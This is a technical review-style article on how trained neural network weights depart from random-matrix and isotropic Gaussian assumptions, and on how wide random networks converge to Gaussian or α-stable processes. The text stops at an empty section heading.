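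Prakash and Martin call outliers that survive shuffling "correlation traps", although shuffling destroys the correlations between weights. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) attributes them to a few abnormally large weights, each acting as a rank-one addition. *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* (2026) also treats them as distinct from a heavy-tailed spectrum. Prakash and Martin found these outliers in OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models too, but have not tested whether they harm those models.

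### From a few outliers to a heavy tail

The random matrix plus a rank-one addition is a simple case of the noise-plus-signal model that Martin and Mahoney (2018) proposed for trained weight matrices in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*. They examined the spectra of old and then-modern image networks. The older or smaller ones, such as LeNet5, had a Marchenko–Pastur bulk with a few outliers, as in the rank-one example. In these networks, the edge of the bulk naturally separates noise from signal.

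Martin and Mahoney found that in AlexNet, Inception and nearly every other large network they examined, the spectrum of the weight matrices decayed slowly, with no edge separating signal from noise. They attribute this to correlations at all size scales and model the spectra with random matrices that have heavy-tailed entries, as Martin and Hinrichs later did.

They could also move a single small network between these regimes by changing the batch size, the number of examples used in each training step. As they reduced it from 500 to 2, the spectra of the network's fully connected layers changed gradually from nearly random to heavy-tailed, and accuracy on new images improved. The architecture and data stayed the same, so a heavy tail depends on how a network is trained as well as on its task. Later work uses the shape of the spectrum to predict a model's quality.

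### Singular values in language models

Training changes the spectra of different kinds of transformer weight matrix by very different amounts. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) compared the spectra of BERT, a 410-million-weight Pythia model and Llama-3.1-8B with the Marchenko–Pastur law. They fitted the law's scale to each matrix because weight decay had shrunk some of them considerably.

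In all three models, the query matrices had large outliers, while the attention-output matrices, which turn the result of attention back into the main signal, stayed close to the law. In Pythia, outliers in the value matrices, which hold the content that attention passes on, grew during training and were more numerous in a late layer than in an early one. Ding also found heavier-tailed weights in query matrices, but such tails alone do not change the spectrum of a large matrix.

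Staats and colleagues then checked whether the outliers relate to what the model processes. Each singular value has an input direction, called a right singular vector, along which the matrix stretches by that amount. They compared these directions with the main directions in which the layer's inputs vary, and recorded the largest match, where 1 means identical. In one of BERT's feed-forward matrices, the match exceeded 0.5 for outliers, compared with about 0.12 expected for random directions in the 768-dimensional space. The match was considerably lower for singular values inside the Marchenko–Pastur range.

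Llama's query matrices showed the same association. Pythia's attention-output matrix showed no significant match in the tenth layer but some in the fifteenth, so these matrices are not entirely random. At the start of Pythia's training, no matrix matched its inputs, but after 1000 updates the largest singular directions of every type of matrix did. The attention-output matrix later lost most of this match. A matrix whose spectrum looks random at the end of training may therefore have learned something earlier.

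#### Small singular values

The feed-forward matrices also had outliers below the lower edge. Such a matrix suppresses certain input directions more than a random matrix would, which can be as useful as amplifying others. To test whether this mattered, Staats and colleagues ranked each Pythia matrix's singular values, divided them into ten equal groups and set one group at a time to zero. Removing the largest tenth always raised the model's perplexity substantially. In the feed-forward matrices, removing the smallest tenth raised perplexity more than removing some of the middle groups.

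Earlier studies had disagreed about whether small singular values matter, and Staats and colleagues traced the disagreement to whether the values were removed before or after fine-tuning (further training). They fine-tuned BERT on a set of yes-or-no questions. When they removed the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning, the final accuracy stayed within the normal variation between runs, but it fell sharply when they removed them afterwards.

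They conclude that fine-tuning relies on small singular values. The result could also arise because a model can adjust its other weights to compensate if it loses these values before fine-tuning, but not if it loses them afterwards. The experiment shows that the fine-tuned model depends on these values, but not that fine-tuning needed them.

#### Outliers in attention matrices

In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to 11 transformers. For LLaMA-2-7B, they reported an average of 1519 outliers per query matrix and 1392 per value matrix, out of 4096 singular values in each.

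These counts are far too high to trust. Dewage and colleagues estimate the noise variance from the median squared singular value, divided by 2 for a square matrix. For a random matrix with σ = 1, the median is about 0.65, so the estimate is 0.33 instead of 1. The usual formula for the edge then gives a cutoff of about 1.14 instead of 2, and 31% of the random matrix's singular values exceed it. That is about 1290 out of 4096, close to the count for the value matrices. They acknowledge that the estimate is approximate and leave shuffled controls to future work.

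Matrix shape also affects the counts. LLaMA-3-8B shares keys and values between attention heads, so each value matrix has only 1024 singular values. On average, 219 of these were outliers, which the paper presents as a sixfold reduction relative to the query matrices. As a proportion of singular values, the difference is smaller, with outliers making up 21% in the value matrices and 37% in the query matrices.

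Dewage and colleagues set every outlier singular value in Mistral-7B's attention matrices to zero. The model's accuracy fell from 81% to 26% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings, and from 63% to 27% on MMLU, a set of exam questions. Random guessing scores 25% on both. In LLaMA-2-7B, removing an equal number of smaller singular values lowered the scores only from 76% to 71% and from 46% to 33%.

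This comparison uses different models, and it matches the number of singular values removed but not their size. In Mistral's query matrices, the outliers accounted for about 87% of the sum of squared singular values, so removing them left little of the matrix. The result shows that large singular values matter, but it does not show that the cutoff separates learned structure from noise.

Direct evidence against such a separation comes from LLaMA-3-8B, where removing just 7013 singular values below the cutoff from the value matrices reduced the MMLU score from 66% to 25%, which is chance level.

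#### Random-looking matrices can still be essential

Staats and colleagues showed the same point in a small image network. They froze its first two layers at their random starting values and trained only the later ones. This network reached 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 53.5% when they trained every layer. They then removed the smaller singular values from the first two layers of both networks, until 80% of the total was gone. The fully trained network still reached 50% accuracy, but the one with frozen layers fell to the accuracy of random guessing.

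The frozen matrices contained no learned structure, but the later layers had learned to use their specific outputs. A match with the Marchenko–Pastur law therefore doesn't justify replacing a matrix with new random numbers or discarding the part that looks random.

#### Large weights in bands

Dewage and colleagues also mapped the individual weights more than four standard deviations from zero. LLaMA-3-8B's query matrices contained 883,337 of them, about 26 times as many as Gaussian weights would produce. Heavy-tailed but independent weights could explain the number of large weights but not their positions, which formed bands along rows in the query matrices and along columns in the attention-output matrices.

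Some of the structure in trained weights repeats across layers. Each layer of a transformer reads from and writes to the same vector, called the residual stream. In LLaMA-2-7B, the query weights that read position 2533 of this vector were unusually large in all 32 layers. This would be practically impossible if the layers were independent, as the isotropic Gaussian assumption treats them.

### Correlations between neighbouring weights and between units

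Singular values can show that a matrix has structure, but not which weights are correlated. Measuring those correlations directly requires many examples of the same pair of weights. Convolutional networks provide such examples because one layer applies many filters of the same shape.

Fortuin and colleagues treated each 3 by 3 filter as a list of nine weights and computed the covariance between each pair of positions across all the filters in a layer. In a small network trained on MNIST, neighbouring weights were strongly correlated. Distant weights were negatively correlated in the first layer and nearly uncorrelated in the second. A ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 had spatial correlations in every layer, with stronger ones in later layers. Fortuin and colleagues suggest that the smoothness of natural images may be responsible. In a fully connected network, they found a similar pattern only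 in the first layer, where each weight belongs to a particular pixel.

They found no such pattern between channels, the separate feature maps that a convolutional layer produces, but note that their method could not have found one. Channels, like hidden units, have no natural order. Exchanging two hidden units, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. Training from independent, identically distributed initial weights does not favour any numbering either, so over many runs every pair of units must have the same average covariance. Filter positions do have a fixed arrangement, since the top left corner is always next to the top middle.

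Averaging the weight covariance over runs can hide almost all of a structure that is visible in the singular values of each run. Suppose the 100 units of a layer always end training in 50 pairs, and the two units in a pair have identical incoming weights. The pairing differs from run to run, so units 1 and 2 are partners in only one run out of 99, and the correlation between their weights, averaged over runs, is about 0.01. But half of the layer's 100 singular values are exactly zero in every run, whatever the pairing, because renumbering the units does not change singular values.

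In Fortuin and colleagues' fully connected network, the covariances between units had no visible pattern, but large ones were more common than they would be with isotropic Gaussian weights. The singular values in the first and third layers also fell off faster than those of a Gaussian matrix.

For a matrix between two hidden layers, the symmetry leaves a Gaussian model with only five free parameters: one mean, one variance and three covariances. The covariances are for two weights in the same row, two in the same column, and two that share neither a row nor a column.

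### Comparing many training runs

One trained network gives only one sample of each weight matrix. The matrix may have a million entries, but pooling them in a histogram treats weights at different positions as draws from the same distribution, which is part of what a researcher wants to test. Retraining the network many times from new random initial weights gives many values at each position, which can be used to estimate the mean and variance at each position and the covariance between any two positions.

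The distribution over runs is therefore closer to a prior, but is not one, because all the runs use the same data and training algorithm, while a prior should cover the range of tasks the network might face.

Hirst and Ramgoolam followed this approach with their 1000 networks, each with three hidden layers of 10 units. They summarised the matrices by 13 averages, such as the sum of the squared weights and the sum of the products of weights in the same row. After training, these averages were typically 64 standard errors from the values expected under the initial Gaussian. The mismatch grew with depth, from 25 standard errors in the first matrix they studied to 57 in the second and 110 in the third.

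Much of the departure from the initial Gaussian is a change of scale. Hirst and Ramgoolam compared the trained weights with that Gaussian without adjusting its variance, and the sum of squares usually changed the most. In the last matrix it rose from 10 to 27. But judging by their numbers, changing the variance alone would not make the Gaussian fit.

The sum of all 100 weights in the last matrix averaged −6.3 over the 1000 runs. If the weights were independent with zero mean and a sum of squares of 27, this average should lie within a few tenths of zero. The weights were not independent either. The squares of the ten row sums totalled 20, whereas independent weights with a common mean and variance would give at least 27 on average, so weights in the same row tended to offset each other.

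The 13-parameter Gaussian, which allows for such effects, is the most general Gaussian distribution over square matrices whose probabilities stay the same when the rows and columns are renumbered together. Its predictions for 39 averages involving products of three or four weights all fell well within one standard deviation of the observed values.

That standard deviation measures the variation between single runs, whereas the mismatch for the initial Gaussian was given in standard errors. With 1000 runs, a standard error is about 32 times smaller than a standard deviation, so the initial Gaussian's typical mismatch of 64 standard errors is about 2 standard deviations. The correlated Gaussian still fits much better, but comparing the two published figures directly exaggerates the difference.

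Adding an L2 penalty kept the later layers closer to the initial Gaussian, though the 13-parameter correlated Gaussian then fitted slightly worse. Width had a larger effect. Hirst and Ramgoolam trained networks with one square matrix between two hidden layers, at widths of 10, 40, 160 and 640 units. As width increased, accuracy rose from 89% to 98% and the weights moved further from the initial Gaussian. The correlated Gaussian also fitted less well, especially for the sums of the third and fourth powers of the weights. These sums measure the skew and tails of individual weights, so at larger widths the weights began to lose their Gaussian shape as well as their independence.

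The step size may account for part of the trend. Hirst and Ramgoolam used the Adam algorithm with a learning rate of 0.01 at every width, and Adam's early steps change each weight by roughly that amount. At width 10, the initial weights are typically about 0.32 in size, so a step changes them by about 3%. At width 640, they are typically about 0.04, so the same step changes them by about 25%. The wider networks had also not settled by the end of training. A learning rate that shrinks with width might produce smaller departures, but Hirst and Ramgoolam did not test this.

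## How independent weights turn a wide network into a Gaussian process

The weights of an untrained network are random, so its output at any input is random too. As the hidden layers widen, the outputs at any finite set of inputs become jointly Gaussian, so the network approaches a Gaussian process. *Priors for Infinite Networks* (Neal, 1996) derived this result for one hidden layer. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017) and *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (Matthews, Rowland and colleagues, 2018) extended it to deeper networks. The derivation uses independent weights with zero mean and equal variance in each layer, but it needs the weights to be Gaussian only in the first layer.

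### One hidden layer

Each unit usually adds a constant, called a bias, to its weighted sum. Suppose the biases are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance σ_b², and the weights entering a layer with n inputs have variance σ_w²/n. If the network's input x has d components, hidden unit j has the pre-activation

h_j(x) = b_j + W_j1 x_1 + … + W_jd x_d.

Its values at several inputs are sums of the same independent Gaussians with different coefficients, so they are jointly Gaussian at any width. Their covariance at two inputs is the kernel

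K^(1)(x, x') = σ_b² + (σ_w²/d)(x_1 x'_1 + … + x_d x'_d).

This step uses all four parts of the isotropic Gaussian assumption. The weights are independent with zero mean, so products of different weights contribute nothing to the covariance. Their equal variance makes the kernel depend on the two inputs only through their dot product, and their Gaussian distribution makes the pre-activations jointly Gaussian. No two units share a weight, so the pre-activations of different units are i.i.d.

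The output unit i then computes

f_i(x) = a_i + V_i1 φ(h_1(x)) + … + V_in φ(h_n(x)),

where φ is the nonlinear function, a_i is a bias and the V_ij are the output weights. The n products in this sum are i.i.d., because both the hidden units and the output weights are. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many i.i.d. terms with finite variance is close to Gaussian whatever the distribution of a single term. The theorem also holds for lists of values, so the outputs at several inputs become jointly Gaussian. Their kernel is

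K^(2)(x, x') = σ_b² + σ_w² E[φ(u)φ(v)],

where u and v are jointly Gaussian with mean zero and the covariances given by K^(1). Neal's argument established that the limit exists without giving this covariance in closed form. Williams, in *Computing with infinite networks*, worked it out for particular choices of φ.

This second step uses the independence, equal variance and zero mean of the output weights, but not their Gaussian shape. Independence allows the use of the central limit theorem, and equal variance gives every hidden unit the same small share of the total. Zero mean matters because even a small nonzero mean adds up over n units.

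The Gaussian limit requires the weights to have finite variance. Neal (2022), in *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks*, points out that the output weights shrink towards zero in this limit, so no hidden unit matters individually, whereas weights with infinite variance lead to a different limit in which some units do.

### How units in the same layer become independent

Two output units f_1 and f_2 receive the same hidden values through different weights. They are uncorrelated at any width because their weights are independent and have mean zero. They are still dependent, because when a draw of the first-layer weights makes the hidden values large, both outputs vary more. Hanin (2021), in *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes*, notes that Neal's thesis overlooked this dependence.

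The dependence disappears as the layer widens. If the hidden values stay fixed and the output weights vary, each output has variance

S = σ_b² + (σ_w²/n)(φ(h_1)² + … + φ(h_n)²),

and the outputs are independent of each other. They share only S, which contains an average over n units. By the law of large numbers, this average settles on its expected value as n grows. Once S no longer differs from one network to the next, the outputs have nothing random in common.

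For ReLU with σ_w² = 2, no bias and pre-activations of variance 1, S has mean 1 and variance 5/n. If the output weights are Gaussian, each output has kurtosis 3 + 15/n, which is 4.5 for 10 hidden units, 3.15 for 100 and 3.015 for 1000.

### Deeper networks

Every further layer repeats the second step with the kernel of the layer below, so for l ≥ 2

K^(l)(x, x') = σ_b² + σ_w² E[φ(u)φ(v)],

where (u, v) is Gaussian with mean zero and covariances from K^(l−1). Only three numbers from the previous layer enter: the variance at x, the variance at x' and the covariance between them.

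Lee, Bahri and colleagues derived this recursion by making the layers infinitely wide one at a time, starting nearest the input. Each layer then receives values from units that are exactly Gaussian and independent. In a real network, the layers have finite width and the units beyond the first hidden layer are slightly dependent, so the ordinary central limit theorem does not apply directly. Matthews and colleagues proved the result with all widths growing together, using a version of the theorem for exchangeable quantities, whose joint distribution stays the same when their order changes.

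Hanin's proof goes through the shared variance S instead:

1. Hold the values of one layer fixed. The units of the next layer are then independent of each other, and each is approximately Gaussian.
2. Their covariance is an average over the units of the fixed layer.
3. Those units depend on each other so weakly that the average still settles on its expected value.
4. The expected value can therefore replace the random covariance, which leaves a Gaussian process.

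The first of these steps also requires a layer's weights to be independent of the values they multiply, and therefore of the weights in all earlier layers.

Deeper networks converge more slowly to the Gaussian limit. In the bias-free ReLU network above, each hidden layer multiplies S by another random factor with mean 1 and variance 5/n, so after L hidden layers of width n the kurtosis of an output is 3(1 + 5/n)^L. With 100 units per layer, the kurtosis is about 3.5 for three hidden layers and 34 for fifty.

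Matthews and colleagues saw the same pattern when they compared 2000 random ReLU networks with 2000 draws from the limiting Gaussian process. At every depth, wider networks matched the Gaussian process more closely, though at a given width the match worsened with depth. They also compared the networks and the Gaussian process as Bayesian models, using networks with three hidden layers of 50 units. The predictions agreed closely on five of six small data sets. On the sixth, about the water resistance of yachts, the finite network predicted clearly better. Sampling the network's posterior for a set of 100 data points took 44 hours on ten processor cores, while the Gaussian process took seconds of matrix arithmetic. The agreement may not carry over to larger problems, which required too much computation for them to test.

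### A worked example with ReLU

Take two inputs of equal length at right angles to each other, with σ_w² = 2 and no bias. The first kernel gives both pre-activations the same variance q and covariance 0, so u and v are independent. The average of ReLU(u) is √(q/2π), and therefore

K^(2)(x, x') = 2 × q/(2π) = q/π.

ReLU halves the mean square, so K^(2)(x, x) = 2 × q/2 = q. The correlation rises from 0 to 1/π, or about 0.32, after one hidden layer because ReLU outputs are never negative. An odd function such as tanh would have left it at 0.

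For later layers the two pre-activations are correlated, and the average has a known closed form, which Lee, Bahri and colleagues reproduce. With these settings the variance stays at q, and a correlation c becomes

c_new = [√(1 − c²) + c(π − arccos c)]/π.

Putting in c = 0.318 gives (0.948 + 0.318 × 1.895)/π, or about 0.49, after two hidden layers. The value rises to 0.60 after the third layer, 0.74 after the fifth and 0.87 after the tenth. One can check these figures with a single wide random network by computing the cosine of the angle between a layer's pre-activations for the two inputs, because averaging over many nearly independent units has the same effect as averaging over many networks.

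For every pair of inputs, the correlation tends to 1 as depth increases, so a very deep ReLU kernel hardly distinguishes one input from another. Lee, Bahri and colleagues found that the accuracy of such kernels eventually fell to chance, once the remaining differences were smaller than the computer's numerical precision.

### Weights that are not Gaussian

Hanin proved the Gaussian process limit for fully connected networks whose weights are i.i.d. with mean zero, variance σ_w²/n and finite higher moments, meaning that the average of every power of a weight is finite. The theorem covers nearly every nonlinear function in use. It also applies to the random function as a whole over a bounded set of inputs, whereas Matthews and colleagues had treated countable lists of inputs.

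Beyond the first layer, the kernel depends on the weight distribution only through σ_w². PyTorch's standard uniform weights, for example, have σ_w² = 1/3 and behave like Gaussian weights with the same variance in the infinite-width limit. In a bias-free ReLU network, σ_w² only sets the overall scale, so if the first layer is Gaussian, uniform weights in the later layers reproduce the correlations of 0.32 and 0.49 exactly.

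The distribution of the biases can't be chosen as freely as that of the weights, because each unit has only one bias and nothing averages out its distribution. A non-Gaussian bias of fixed variance therefore leaves the output non-Gaussian at any width. Hanin assumes Gaussian biases for this reason, and mentions the alternative of letting their variance shrink to zero as the layer widens.

#### How fast the distribution becomes Gaussian

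Non-Gaussian weights add a second source of error at finite width. With Gaussian weights, a unit is exactly Gaussian once the previous layer's values are fixed, so the only error comes from the fluctuation of S. With other weights, the unit is only approximately Gaussian even with those values fixed.

Balasubramanian and Ross (2026), in *Finite-Dimensional Gaussian Approximation for Deep Neural Networks*, bounded the total error for general independent weights. They measured it by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance one has to move the outcomes of one distribution to turn it into the other. Their theorem allows the layers to widen at any relative rates, and it allows weights leaving different units to have different distributions if their variances agree.

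The guaranteed convergence rate is very slow. For H hidden layers of comparable width n, the bound shrinks roughly like n to the power −(1/6)^H, provided that all moments are finite. With two hidden layers the exponent is −1/36, so the network must be 2³⁶ (about 69 billion) times wider to halve the bound. Balasubramanian and Ross attribute the slow rate largely to a smoothing step that their proof repeats in every layer. They presume that the best possible rate is about n^(−1/2), although it may require extra assumptions.

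Celli (2026), in *Wide neural networks with general weights*, obtained the rate n^(−1/2) under stricter conditions. For a single input, the theorem requires Gaussian biases with nonzero variance and weights with a finite moment of order 5 × 2^(L+1), where L is the number of hidden layers. That is the 20th moment for one hidden layer and the 80th for three. Uniform and Laplace weights meet this moment requirement, but power-law weights fail it once the network is deep enough. For several inputs, Celli also requires conditions on the limiting kernel and on the average slope of the nonlinear function.

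Celli's bounds are explicit, so they allow the depth to grow with the width, but only about as fast as the cube root of log₂ n. The cube root of half of log₂ n, which is close to the limit in the single-input theorem, is about 2.2 for a width of one million and 2.5 for a width of one billion. These need not be the greatest depths at which real networks stay nearly Gaussian, because Celli shows that the limit is not sharp. For Gaussian weights and ReLU, the distance at a single input vanishes whenever the depth becomes negligible compared with the width. The kurtosis formula 3(1 + 5/n)^L leads to the same condition. Whether this condition is enough for general weights and general nonlinear functions remains open.

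#### Convolutional networks

*Tensor Programs I* (Yang, 2019) extended the Gaussian process limit to most modern architectures, including recurrent networks and networks with attention or normalisation layers. A convolutional network approaches this limit as its number of channels grows. The same filter acts at every position of an image, so the positions within a channel remain correlated in the limit, while different channels become independent.

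*Gaussian equivalence for CNN with non-Gaussian weights* (Bassetti and De Palma, 2026) proves the Gaussian process limit for convolutional networks, including those with pooling, padding and strides. The weights must be i.i.d. with mean zero, and only finitely many of their moments need to be finite. Earlier results for non-Gaussian weights, which used Yang's general framework, required either finite moments of every order or tails about as light as a Gaussian's.

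The number of finite moments the weights need depends on the kind of convergence. For a ReLU network evaluated at a finite set of images, a finite moment of order slightly above two is enough. This covers a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, although its kurtosis is infinite. For convergence of the whole random function, the proof requires a finite moment of order greater than the number of values in an input image, which is 3072 for the colour photographs in CIFAR-10. Gaussian, uniform and Laplace weights meet this condition because all their moments are finite, but Student-t weights with fewer than 3072 degrees of freedom do not. The proof uses the extra moments to control how much the function can vary between nearby inputs, so the requirement may be due more to the method than to convolutional networks themselves.

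### Weights that are not independent

Independence is also stronger than necessary. Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner (2023), in *Beyond IID Weights*, replaced it with four conditions on the weight matrix of each layer after the first, and they call weights that satisfy them pseudo-i.i.d.:

1. Renumbering the rows, or the columns, leaves the distribution of the matrix unchanged.
2. The entries have mean zero and variance σ²/n, and are uncorrelated.
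3. For any fixed numbers a_1, …, a_n, the eighth moment of the sum a_1 W_i1 + … + a_n W_in is proportional to (a_1² + … + a_n²)⁴/n⁴, as it would be for independent Gaussian weights.
4. For two different columns j and k, the average of W_pj W_qj W_rk W_sk approaches σ⁴/n² if p = q and r = s, and becomes negligible in comparison otherwise. These are the values for independent columns.

Exchangeability and the lack of correlation support an argument like the central limit theorem. The third condition rules out sums that are occasionally enormous, and the fourth makes the units of a layer independent in the limit. A rank-one weight matrix shows why the fourth is necessary. Its rows are all multiples of the same random row, so the pre-activations are all multiples of one number and stay dependent at any width.

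Several kinds of random matrix satisfy the conditions. One is a random orthogonal matrix, whose rows are perpendicular and of equal length, so its entries are dependent. Another is a low-rank matrix, the product of two thinner random matrices, if its rank grows in proportion to its size. A third is a matrix that is zero outside certain blocks and whose rows and columns are then randomly reordered. Lowering the rank or removing blocks has the same effect in the limit as using a full matrix with a proportionally smaller variance.

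These matrices have different singular values. In a square orthogonal matrix they are all equal, in a Gaussian matrix they follow the quarter-circle form of the Marchenko–Pastur law, and in a matrix of half the full rank half of them are zero. When the variances match, all three matrices give the same Gaussian process. A departure from the Marchenko–Pastur law therefore doesn't show that the Gaussian process limit fails.

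Nait Saada and colleagues also simulated seven-layer tanh networks. With 30 units per layer, the histogram of a fifth-layer pre-activation already matched the limit very well for several kinds of pseudo-i.i.d. weights. A ReLU network of that size would be further from its limit, since the kurtosis formula gives 5.6 for four hidden layers of 30 Gaussian-weighted units. Tanh keeps the hidden values between −1 and 1, which probably explains most of the difference.

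### Why the first layer is an exception

The first layer's input dimension depends only on the data, not on the width of the hidden layers. Each first-layer pre-activation is therefore a sum of a fixed number of terms, and it is Gaussian only if the weights and biases are. The output still converges to a Gaussian process because the later layers sum over many units, but its kernel depends on the first-layer weight distribution even in the infinite-width limit.

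The effect is easiest to see with inputs that are zero except in one component, a common way to encode categories. Two such inputs that are nonzero in different components are at right angles, and each first-layer pre-activation is a single weight times a constant. The table gives the correlation between the pre-activations for two such inputs in a bias-free ReLU network. The first-layer weight distributions all have the same variance and differ only in shape.

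| First-layer weights | After one hidden layer | After two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| +1 or −1 with equal probability, rescaled | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Uniform | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Gaussian | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Laplace | 0.25 | 0.45 |

The shape of the weights in later layers has no influence on these numbers in the limit.

When an input has many components of similar size, the first-layer sum is close to Gaussian and the differences between the rows shrink. Tsuchida, Roosta-Khorasani and Gallagher (2017) showed in *Invariance of Weight Distributions in Rectified MLPs* that, for certain nonlinear functions, the kernels of all weight distributions with mean zero and a finite third absolute moment approach the Gaussian kernel.

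They also showed that for ReLU every rotation-invariant distribution of a unit's incoming weights gives the same kernel up to a constant factor. The unit's weight vector is a length r times a random direction, and because ReLU(ra) = r ReLU(a) for positive r, the length factors out of the unit's output. For rotation-invariant weights the length and the direction are independent, so the distribution of lengths affects the kernel only through the average of r².

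A wide network still converges to a Gaussian process when the first-layer weights entering each unit are correlated, because it is enough for the rows of the first weight matrix to be i.i.d. If those weights are Gaussian with covariance matrix C, the first kernel becomes σ_b² + xᵀCx'. A prior that correlates the weights of neighbouring pixels, as in the trained image networks of Fortuin and colleagues, therefore gives a Gaussian process with a different kernel.

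### Random matrices and trained ones

All these theorems describe a network's outputs at fixed inputs when the weights are random. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) distinguishes this from the case of a single network with fixed weights and varying inputs, which most of the theory does not address. A trained network is a single set of weights, so conditions such as exchangeability are meaningful only for the distribution over many training runs.

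Under that distribution, rows and columns between hidden layers remain exchangeable, but the nonzero mean and the correlations within rows in Hirst and Ramgoolam's trained networks violate the second pseudo-i.i.d. condition.

A matrix whose distribution meets all four conditions can still break the limit if it depends on the signals that pass through it. For example, the 1000 by 1000 Gaussian matrix with the added rank-one part 3uvᵀ satisfies the conditions as the width grows if the signs of the entries of u and v are chosen at random, independently of everything else. An incoming signal with entries of 1 and −1 is then nearly orthogonal to v, and the added part contributes about 0.1 to a pre-activation whose typical size is 1. If v instead has the same signs as the signal, the contribution is 3, although the matrix on its own has the same distribution in both cases. Training can produce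 the second case because it adjusts the weights to the data, as the matches that Staats and colleagues found between outliers and inputs suggest. How much of this alignment survives as the width grows depends on how the learning rate and the initial weights scale with width.

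## Weight distributions that change the infinite-width limit

In the Gaussian process limit, no hidden unit matters on its own, because even the largest output weight shrinks to zero. If each of n output weights has variance 1/n, the largest typically has a magnitude of about 0.04 when n is 10,000 and about 0.005 when n is a million. Neal considered this a defect of Gaussian priors. Lee and colleagues quote his complaint that such units do not represent hidden features "that capture important aspects of the data".

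The limit has two other drawbacks. A network's outputs become independent, so data about one output don't help predict another. The kernel is also fixed in advance, so data cannot change which inputs the model treats as similar. Some weight distributions avoid one of the three drawbacks, and a few avoid all of them.

### Independent weights with infinite variance

The central limit theorem requires finite variance. A standard Cauchy variable V has infinite variance because P(|V| > t) is close to 2/(πt) when t is large. The sum of n independent standard Cauchy variables, divided by n, is again exactly standard Cauchy. A network with n hidden units that take values 1 or −1, and independent standard Cauchy output weights divided by n, therefore has a standard Cauchy output at every width.

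The largest rescaled weight in this network does not shrink to zero as n grows. The probability that its absolute value is less than x tends to exp(−2/(πx)), so its median absolute value tends to 0.92. The output has a median absolute value of 1, so a single unit often accounts for much of it.

A symmetric distribution is α-stable if the sum of n independent draws, divided by n^(1/α), has the same distribution as one draw. The exponent α lies between 0 and 2, with α = 2 for the Gaussian and α = 1 for the Cauchy. When α < 2, the tails fall off as t^(−α) and the variance is infinite.

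Jung, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *α-Stable Convergence of Heavy-Tailed Infinitely-Wide Neural Networks*, proved that deep networks with i.i.d. infinite-variance weights have an α-stable limit. The weights need not be α-stable themselves. They only have to be symmetric with tails that fall off roughly as t^(−α), and the network must scale them down by a factor of roughly n^(1/α). A form of universality therefore survives, with the tail exponent and the scale taking over the role of the variance. If the weights and biases are exactly α-stable with scales σ_w and σ_b, the scale σ of the pre-activations follows the recursion

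σ_new^α = σ_b^α + σ_w^α E[|φ(Y)|^α],

where Y is a pre-activation in the layer below. For α = 2 this is the variance recursion of the Gaussian case.

The outputs are still independent in this limit. A few hidden units dominate each output, but these units generally differ between outputs because the weights to each output are drawn separately.

Random functions from these networks contain jump-like changes. When a unit's input weights and its output weight are all very large, even a smooth activation function such as tanh produces a tall, steep step, and the other units do not average it away. In *Wide Stable Neural Networks*, Soto (2024) proved that the random functions converge as whole functions and that the posteriors converge along with the priors.

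Soto's theorem covers activation functions that grow more slowly than linearly, which excludes ReLU. If the input weights are α-stable with α below 2, a ReLU unit's output has tails that fall off as t^(−α). The average of |φ(Y)|^α is then infinite, and the recursion breaks down. Soto suggests that a limit for ReLU, if one exists, may need a different scaling.

#### Bayesian regression without a covariance

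Bayesian regression with a Gaussian process needs only matrix algebra, because the kernel determines the whole distribution. An α-stable process with α below 2 has no covariance, and Neal knew of no simple way to characterise it. *Posterior Inference on Shallow Infinitely Wide Bayesian Neural Networks* (Loría and Bhadra, 2023) gives an inference method for networks with one hidden layer. It treats a symmetric α-stable variable as a Gaussian variable with random variance. A Cauchy variable, for example, is one standard Gaussian divided by the absolute value of another, independent one.

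Their hidden units output 1 on one side of a hyperplane and −1 on the other. For m data points, all that matters about a unit is which points lie on which side, so a vector τ of m signs describes it completely. Let q_k be the probability that a random unit produces the pattern τ_k. Loría and Bhadra give each pattern a random positive scale s_k. Given these scales, the data are jointly Gaussian with covariance matrix

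s_1 q_1^(2/α) τ_1τ_1ᵀ + s_2 q_2^(2/α) τ_2τ_2ᵀ + … + σ²I,

where σ² is the noise variance. Their algorithm repeatedly draws scales that are compatible with the data and applies the usual Gaussian process formulas to each draw. When α = 2, every scale equals 1 and the covariance is fixed.

With a single input variable, a hyperplane is a threshold between two neighbouring data points. The function therefore changes by an independent random step across each gap. A Gaussian prior sets the typical size of each step in advance, so the model tends to spread a sudden jump over several gaps. An α-stable prior allows one step to be far larger than the rest.

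The number of patterns grows quickly with the number of input variables d, and the total number of operations grows as m^(d+2), where m is the number of data points. The yacht data that Matthews and colleagues used has 308 points and six inputs, so it would require about 10²⁰ operations.

### One random variance for a whole layer

*Deep Kernel Posterior Learning under Infinite Variance Prior Weights* (Loría and Bhadra, 2024) changes the prior to avoid this problem and extend the approach to deep networks. In each layer after the first, every weight is a finite-variance weight multiplied by the same √s, where s is drawn once per layer from a positive, heavy-tailed distribution. Over repeated draws every weight has infinite variance, but the weights within a layer are no longer independent. Given the scales, the limit is a Gaussian process whose kernel follows a recursion like that for Gaussian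 weights, with an extra factor of s in each layer.

This prior makes the kernel random and the outputs dependent. It does not resolve Neal's complaint about negligible units, because all the units in a layer have the same scale and none stands out from the rest.

Loría and Bhadra tested both methods on a step function of one variable, with noise of standard deviation 0.5. The root-mean-square prediction error was 0.52 for the 2023 method and 0.57 for the 2024 method, compared with 0.69 and 0.77 for two conventional Gaussian process programs. Even predicting the function exactly would give an error of about 0.5 because of the noise.

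The evidence from real data is less clear. On the yacht data, the 2024 method had an error of 0.31, against 0.48 for the better conventional Gaussian process and 3.88 for the Gaussian process limit of a network with Gaussian weights. On the Boston house-price data, it tied with the best conventional Gaussian process. The method also gives each input variable its own random scale in the first layer, so it can learn which inputs matter. This ability may explain more of the gain on real data than the heavy tails do.

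### A random variance for each hidden unit

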